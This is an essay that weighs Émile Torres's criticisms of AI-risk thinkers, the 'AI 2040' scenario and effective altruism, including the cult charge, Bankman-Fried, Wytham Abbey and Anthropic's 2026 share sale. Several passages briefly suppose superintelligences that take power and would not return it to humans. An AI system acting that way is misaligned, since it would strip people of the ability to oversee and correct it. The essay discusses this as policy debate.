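Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) answers Pinker's four arguments for doubting that superintelligence is dangerous. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres quotes a passage that contrasts two outcomes. In one, scientists get the time to solve alignment and humanity enters the future with confidence. In the other, humanity outlaws any AI that could outthink it and ends up in "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Torres infers that Alexander wants a superintelligence to turn willing people into digital super-beings, and calls him a pro-extinctionist.

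In the passage, Alexander rejects a permanent ban. He doesn't mention uploading, and the "early grave" suggests that he thinks a ban would be bad for humans too. He also wants to slow down first. In *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, a post that otherwise attacks him, Mowshowitz (2026) says that Alexander clearly still supports a global pause.

Alexander favours the plan in "AI 2040". In this scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, AI research becomes public, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In their summary on the EA Forum, Rodriguez and Cox emphasise a cautious decade in which people spread the technology's power widely and keep everything reversible. Torres focuses on what comes afterwards, when humans willingly hand all the power to "virtuous" superintelligences.

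Torres has a point about the handover. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the scenario's authors wrote that "in practice we should mostly be handing off to the AIs at this point". He was defending the use of AIs to solve hard philosophical problems, and admitted that making them competent enough might be very difficult. Humans survive in this future, so it counts as disempowerment rather than extinction. But they probably couldn't take power back from superintelligences that didn't want to return it, so the promise of reversibility is least reliable when humans would most need it.

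Expecting successors is also different from wanting them. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, George Hotz, writing as geohot (2026), mocks the scenario because even a superintelligence would have to wait three weeks for the boat from China. He adds that machines, "or some hybrid", will probably succeed humanity in the long run. This is a forecast that people who dread the prospect could share.

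### Why Torres puts doomers and accelerationists in one camp

In a review, Torres argues that the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is missing the words "in the near future". The best evidence for this is a footnote in a 2024 report from their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It says that failing to build smarter-than-human systems "someday" would be tragic, and that humanity should build them once it knows how to do so safely. Arc, citing the review, agrees that the two think a benevolent superintelligence might be feasible later. Torres goes too far in writing that they want one "as quickly as possible", since they put the odds of doom above 95% and want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier research.

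Torres then turns to interviews in which Yudkowsky is much franker than in the book. He told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that being replaced by a better organism didn't worry him, and that his concern was that "the organism won't be better". He told Faggella that if sacrificing all of humanity were the only reliable way to get godlike beings who care about each other and have fun, he would "ultimately make that trade-off", but added that we don't face that choice. Truthdig includes the caveat, but then says he would make the trade "happily", which he didn't say.

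In another conversation, Yudkowsky wondered whether people might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. Torres takes this as a plan to eliminate us. But in the same passage Yudkowsky sees a case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without brain upgrades, so he may have meant moving people rather than killing them. He is harsher about future generations, comparing having an ordinary child, once better ones are possible, to deliberately having a disabled one, in language that Torres rightly calls offensive. Humanity would still die out if existing people kept their choice but ordinary births came to look unethical. On this evidence, Torres's reading is fair, at least about what Yudkowsky would accept.

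Torres treats doomers and accelerationists as rivals within one camp, because both would accept a world without *Homo sapiens* if the successors were good enough. Reviewing the same book, *The Argument* dismissed talk of Yudkowsky's personality and AI-world politics as not worth anyone's time when the question is whether we are heading for mass extinction. The review is right about the danger, since an ASI would be no safer if Yudkowsky's hopes for the future were strange. But his hopes do matter for deciding what should happen if someone solves alignment.

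For now, Torres and Yudkowsky want much the same thing from governments. Torres agrees that an uncontrollable ASI would probably kill everyone and calls for a permanent ban, while Yudkowsky and Soares want a ban that lasts until ASI is safe. This difference would matter if someone credibly announced that alignment was solved. In October 2025, Torres thought nobody was anywhere close to ASI. A year later, ASI looked much closer, and Alexander reminded Pinker that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

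### Would people fight a handover?

*Would the Singularity Foment War?* is about how the world would get from human rule to AI rule, a transition that Torres thinks the advocates of "AI 2040" have neglected. Torres starts from the premise that almost none of the roughly 8.3 billion people on Earth want ASI, or any other digital posthumans, to take over. If a tiny minority handed over power anyway, the rest might resist. Torres presents this as a hypothesis and says they personally support no response beyond "debate and persuasion".

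Surveys support a weaker premise. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% thought superhuman AI should either never be developed or not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as fast as possible. But the 64% includes people who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe, which is roughly Alexander's position, as well as people who would never accept it.

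In 2021, IE University in Spain came closer to asking about rule by machines when it surveyed 2,769 people in 11 countries about giving some of their national parliament's seats to an AI. In Europe 51% were in favour, as were 75% in China, while 60% of Americans were against. Giving an AI some seats is very different from rule by ASI, and the respondents may not have thought hard about it. Even so, the answers are hard to reconcile with near-unanimous rejection.

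They also bear on a reply that Torres calls "highly dubious", that people would come round to the idea once they understood its benefits. Some people might. Opposition also doesn't usually turn into war. People tolerate many things they would vote against, especially when change comes slowly and makes them richer, and the economy in "AI 2040" roughly doubles every year. Torres's hypothesis is most plausible for a sudden handover by a few companies, which "AI 2040" also aims to prevent.

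### Torres's own view of extinction

Torres doesn't think human extinction is always wrong. In *Human Extinction* they defend what they call the equivalence view, that extinction is bad or wrong only to the extent that the way it happens is bad or wrong. On this view, if everyone freely chose not to have children and humanity died out as a result, nobody would have done anything wrong.

This is consistent with Torres's accusation that others are pro-extinctionist. Torres objects to the ASI race because a few companies are deciding for everyone, in a way that could kill billions of people, whereas people who choose childlessness decide for themselves.

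The equivalence view narrows Torres's complaint. Suppose posthumans arrived peacefully, left us alone, and every ordinary human over the next few centuries freely chose to have no children. On this view, that choice would be no more wrong than the same choice in a world without posthumans. Torres could still deny that such a scenario would ever happen.

A LessWrong essay, *Unpicking Extinction*, also gives weight to how the last generations live and die, but adds that we should delay extinction by default because it is irreversible. The equivalence view gives no such reason for delay. Yet Torres ends the review of Yudkowsky and Soares by urging readers to value our species "as an end in itself". If the species has that kind of value, its painless disappearance would seem to be a loss too.

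## Is it a religion, and is effective altruism a cult?

Torres describes the worldview behind the race to build artificial superintelligence as a religion, and effective altruism as a cult. The first claim is about what people believe and the second is about how a group treats its members, so either could be true without the other.

### The comparison with religion

Asterisk quotes Torres calling TESCREALism "a new, secular religion" in which people create their own heaven. Believers expect a machine with godlike powers to turn the world into a paradise where nobody need die, dividing history into before and after. Population Balance's *Highway to Hell*, the summary of an interview with Torres, mentions "God-like AI" together with immortality and the colonisation of space, and Torres's Tech Policy Press essay is about an industry trying to build "digital gods".

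Some of this religious vocabulary comes from the believers. In *God in the Machine*, O'Gieblyn, who read Kurzweil after leaving Bible school and losing her Christian faith, recounts that he expects us to become "spiritual machines". Torres takes the phrase "Age of Miracles" from Amodei and mocks it in the title of *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap* (2026).

Whether all this amounts to a religion depends on the definition. The Victorian anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion as belief in spiritual beings, which would rule this out because ASI would be a machine that engineers built and could, at least at first, switch off. Émile Durkheim defined religion as beliefs and practices about sacred things that unite people in a moral community. Rationalists and effective altruists have the community, but Musk and Altman don't belong to anything like a congregation.

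William James's approach, which looks for religion in personal experience, fits best. In *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, Horváth and Lovász use it to argue that transhumanism is a religion, since it can involve a feeling of transcendence and a sense of access to hidden knowledge. Their argument covers only one of the seven ideologies. It also depends on what transhumanists feel, which varies from person to person, and an engineer who expects ASI in five years may feel neither.

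Looser definitions of religion include almost everything. In *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015), Alexander tried the comparison on investing, medicine and not stepping in front of buses. The last fits because it has a commandment, a ritual (looking both ways) and severe punishment for those who disobey. *Realtime Techpocalypse* would also have an eschatology if worrying about the world getting worse counts as one.

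Alexander then conceded that some movements are more like religions than others, because they give people a whole outlook and most of their friends. He preferred to call such movements communities, and he warned that their members tend to take evidence against a core belief as a personal attack. His examples were environmentalism and social justice, but the description fits the rationalists at least as well.

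None of this shows that a forecast is false. A commenter on LessWrong's *Is rationalism a religion?* complains that people call a movement a religion to imply that it is dogmatic without having to argue it. Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, comes close to doing this. He heard Musk predict that money won't matter in 2036, took it seriously for a while, and then decided that it "wasn't an economic prediction at all" but a religious vision. It may well be a bad prediction, but anyone can check it in 2036.

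The comparison does give a reason to discount the believers' confidence, because people who would love to live for ever are poor judges of whether they will. This weakens Kurzweil's testimony about paradise more than it weakens warnings of extinction, since few people want those to be true. Some, though, seem to enjoy being among the minority who see the end coming.

Brennan replies in Asterisk that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister in doing so. That is a good answer to anyone who objects to secular people having a purpose. But Torres mainly objects to the particular utopia being proposed and to who would be missing from it, and they could make that objection without mentioning religion.

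### The cult charge

On 18 December 2025 Torres published *Effective Altruism Is a Dangerous Cult — Here's Why*, which tries to show how the movement "instantiates a cult". Torres repeated the charge nine months later in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). Accusers and defenders both tend to choose criteria that suit them, so a test from someone with no stake in the dispute is fairer. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied "thought reform" in Communist China, proposed in 1981 that cults have a charismatic leader whom members come to worship, use coercive persuasion, and exploit their members for the benefit of those at the top.

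Effective altruism has well-known figures but no leader whom members have to obey. The best known are William MacAskill, who founded it with Ord, and the philosopher Peter Singer, whose writings inspired it. Yudkowsky is closer to a guru for the related rationalist community, but its members regularly upvote posts attacking him on the site he founded.

There isn't much sign of coercion either. *How to prevent EA from ever turning into a cult*, a post on the movement's own forum, points out that nobody has to pay a fee, take an oath or pass an initiation to call themselves an effective altruist, and that nobody punishes those who leave. This is mostly right, though many members voluntarily pledge a tenth of their income. Torres left in 2019 and has denounced the movement ever since. Leaving is surely harder for someone whose job, flat and friends all come from effective altruism than for someone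 who only makes a regular donation to a malaria charity.

The movement's published self-criticism is evidence for both sides. After Bankman-Fried's company collapsed, about ten effective altruists wrote a long joint critique and posted it publicly on the forum, which a cult would not have allowed. But they withheld their names and said that people who criticized the movement openly could lose their careers and funding.

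The evidence of exploitation is more troubling. The New Atlantis' *Shouldn’t charity serve the needs of recipients, not givers?* mentions a 2023 report in *Time* of sexual harassment and abuse in one of the movement's group houses, and says it is hard to take in such stories and "not think: cult". But this would meet Lifton's criterion only if the leaders had taken part or protected the culprits.

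The way money moves through effective altruism is mostly evidence against calling it a cult. Cult leaders usually live off their followers, but Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint, that the movement has become "a playground and safety net" for its own members. If so, it is a self-serving subculture, which is bad for a charity but isn't what Lifton meant by a cult.

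Many other lists of criteria include deceptive recruitment, and Torres has more evidence for that. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* draws on the researcher Mollie Gleiberman to argue that the movement talked to newcomers about global poverty while keeping its core interest in existential risk for insiders. According to Techdirt, influential members wrote that this was the best way to grow. That would be a real deception if it was general policy. But it had certainly ended by 2022, when MacAskill published a popular book on longtermism, *What We Owe the Future*, and the movement was openly paying publicists to promote the idea. Torres (2022) attacked that campaign in *Selling "longtermism"*.

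So the charge doesn't hold for the movement as a whole, though it may hold for some of the small groups around it. An early supporter complains in *The sad decline of effective altruism* that the movement has become "entangled with cults". A forum post, *EA 1.0 vs. EA 2.0*, claims that a cult called Leverage Research took control of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2018, when a Leverage member became the Centre's chief executive. That account is disputed, and even if it were true, it would mean only that a cult had captured one organisation.

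The best evidence on whether effective altruism is a cult would come from people who have left it. Torres would have to give up the word "cult" if most of them kept their friends and found other work without trouble, and the movement's defenders would have to reconsider if many described shunning or threats.

### Bankman-Fried, MacAskill and Wytham Abbey

The September 2026 post is more about hypocrisy than mind control. Torres compares the movement's leaders to televangelists who preach modesty but fly on private jets.

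Their main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who is serving 25 years for fraud. In 2012 MacAskill took him to lunch and persuaded him to "earn to give" by taking a highly paid job and donating much of the salary. Nobody seriously disputes this, and there is little doubt that MacAskill went on helping him. Court filings from the lawsuit over Twitter include messages from March 2022 in which MacAskill tried to interest Musk in buying the company with Bankman-Fried. When Musk asked whether he vouched for Bankman-Fried, MacAskill answered "Very much so!"

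Bankman-Fried worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism for roughly two months, not the year that Torres reports. He left the trading firm Jane Street in the autumn of 2017 and started his own trading firm that November.

Torres also writes that MacAskill and others "intentionally spread lies" about how humbly Bankman-Fried lived. The humble image was false, since he lived in a $35 million penthouse in the Bahamas. But the people who repeated it were lying only if they knew it was false, and the price of the penthouse isn't evidence that they knew. Carelessness is easier to establish, because *Time* reported in 2023 that several leaders of the movement, including MacAskill, had received warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before the collapse.

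According to Torres, earning to give teaches that taking part in something immoral is "perfectly fine" if it brings in more for charity. But in 2017 MacAskill co-wrote career advice saying that taking a seriously harmful job for the greater good is nearly always a mistake, and when FTX fell he condemned the apparent fraud and pointed to his earlier writing. Torres could reply that a movement that ranks careers by their total effects makes such advice easy to ignore. That would be an argument about the philosophy and wouldn't show that MacAskill approved of stealing.

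Torres says the movement secretly bought a "literal castle" for $18.5 million. The building is Wytham Abbey, which is a fifteenth-century manor house, not a castle. The purchase did happen, and The New Atlantis gives a matching price of £15 million. The New Atlantis calculates that the same money could have saved 3,458 people from malaria, at about £4,300 each. The comparison is a little unfair, since a charity can resell a house, but it uses the movement's own way of calculating.

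"Secretly" is an exaggeration. Many members learned of the purchase only when Torres tweeted about it in late 2022, so the organisation had clearly not gone out of its way to tell them. But Torres's post links to a *New Yorker* profile of MacAskill that had mentioned the house that August. Torres also misreads the profile. Torres's caption says the movement bought the building "in hopes of recruiting the next Bankman-Fried", and the post presents a line from the profile as the movement's justification: that it could make sense "to spend thousands of dollars to recruit the next Sam Bankman-Fried". That line was about recruitment spending in general, since thousands of dollars would not buy a manor house.

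Torres's claim that the promotion budget for *What We Owe the Future* was $10 million has the weakest support. Torres also says that one of several publicity firms was getting $12,000 a month. Their source is an unnamed whistleblower at one of the firms, who also spoke to the *Washington Post*. She may be right, but she described a "budget ceiling", the most a campaign may spend, and Torres doesn't say how much this one spent. At $12,000 a month, a firm would take nearly 70 years to earn $10 million. Torres contrasts the budget with MacAskill's statement that he gives away half his income, but a donor-funded campaign doesn't contradict that statement.

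### Anthropic's ties and its flotation

Torres wrote the post because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. They call the company "basically an EA organization", say Amodei was "among the very first EAs", and conclude that the sale will bring the movement billions of dollars.

The history supports Torres's view. Amodei was one of the first fifty people to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports that *Time* found deep ties to effective altruism among Anthropic's early staff and funders. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, and Bankman-Fried's companies later invested about $500 million. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan got to know each other as doctoral students while discussing which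 charitable causes do the most good.

Anthropic's leaders reject the effective altruist label in replies collected by Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. Amodei says he isn't a member. His sister Daniela, the company's president, said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and the philosopher Amanda Askell called effective altruism "not a theme of the organization". These replies are about the name, which a company under attack from the White House has good reason to avoid. eNCA writes in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that Amodei "now denies any link", a denial that is hard to reconcile with the pledge.

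Still, a company can have effective altruist founders without being an effective altruist organisation. Calling Anthropic "basically" one overlooks how it differs from the Centre for Effective Altruism, which exists to promote the movement. Anthropic sells a product to customers who mostly don't care about effective altruism.

The forecast about money looks better. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard reports that its seven founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. Weinberg had already described "enormous riches" on their way to nonprofits in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, and Stock (2026) titled her article on the subject *Effective Altruism’s big payday*.

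Nobody knows how much of this will go to effective altruist causes. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and Pollard reports open questions about their priorities. The phrase "to EA" is also ambiguous. A billion dollars for mosquito nets would be a major success for effective altruism as an idea, but it wouldn't pay for the movement's conferences or fellowships. Torres's worry applies to money for the movement's own institutions and for AI safety.

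### Other attacks and defences in autumn 2026

Others unexpectedly joined Torres in criticizing effective altruism that autumn. In mid-September the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a memo that circulated in the White House a week later described the movement as a cultish fringe that puts "shrimp over families". The movement was an easy target for Republicans. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of its members leaned left. Shyam Sankar, an executive at the defence software company Palantir, called effective altruists a "Leninist vanguard" in the Free Press essay *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026).

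Sankar and Torres both see effective altruism as a hidden power behind AI, but Sankar thinks it is trying to keep Americans from having the technology, while Torres thinks it helped start the race to build it. There is evidence for both views. The movement's biggest funder, then called Open Philanthropy, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and money from the movement has since funded much of the campaign for regulation.

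Critics on the left focused more on wealth. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite took up the movement because it justified their hoarding. Jacob Davis, in the Jacobin article, had better numbers. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted roughly $840 million in 2025. Nearly $490 million of that, or 58%, went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI safety, and about $150 million went to global health and development. Davis also argued that AI safety is no longer neglected, given Anthropic's valuation. That argument is weaker, because investors were buying a share of AI profits, and the valuation doesn't measure how much anyone spends on safety.

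In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) answered the Trump administration with different figures. He wrote that donors using evaluators such as GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save more than 340,000 lives. He also cited an *Economist* cover that called effective altruism "this century's biggest idea" and a poll showing majority support among people familiar with its tenets. People who know a movement's tenets often already like it, so the poll is weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

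The libertarian magazine Reason titled a podcast "Is Effective Altruism Really a Doom Cult?", and its hosts spent about half an hour on the movement. Torres agreed with the *Economist* on one point, the movement's importance, and promised in the subtitle of *Could AI-Assisted Hackers Shut Down the Internet?* (2026) to explain "how Effective Altruism is taking over the world". The movement has more money within reach than ever before, but it probably isn't taking over the world, since its most successful alumnus denies that he ever joined.

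### Torres's accuracy and tone

Besides Brennan's complaint about lumping people together, effective altruists and rationalists object that Torres quotes selectively and assumes the worst.

Torres and defenders of longtermism have long argued over a quotation from Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran Bankman-Fried's charitable fund. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Beckstead wrote that it seemed more plausible to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that people in rich countries do more for innovation and growth. Torres has often cited this as proof of where longtermism leads. Defenders reply that other things are not equal, since saving a life costs far less in a poor country, and that longtermists, including Beckstead, have supported charities that work there. They are right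 about the practical advice, but Torres quotes the sentence accurately, and a reader may reasonably find it repellent even with the qualification.

The mistakes about Wytham Abbey are harder to defend, as are the words Torres added to Musk's bootloader post and to Yudkowsky's remark about sacrificing humanity. In each case the original was already embarrassing, and Torres's version made it worse. This pattern suggests that Torres doesn't check damaging claims carefully enough. But Torres does link to sources, and those links were usually how a reader could catch the mistakes.

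Torres tells readers in the headline of the September post that they don't hate effective altruism enough, and in the post calls Musk "one of the most evil people on Earth". The post opens with a colleague at a Cambridge research centre telling Torres in 2019 that "Effective Altruism is the devil". Torres says they strongly disagreed at the time but came to agree within a few months.
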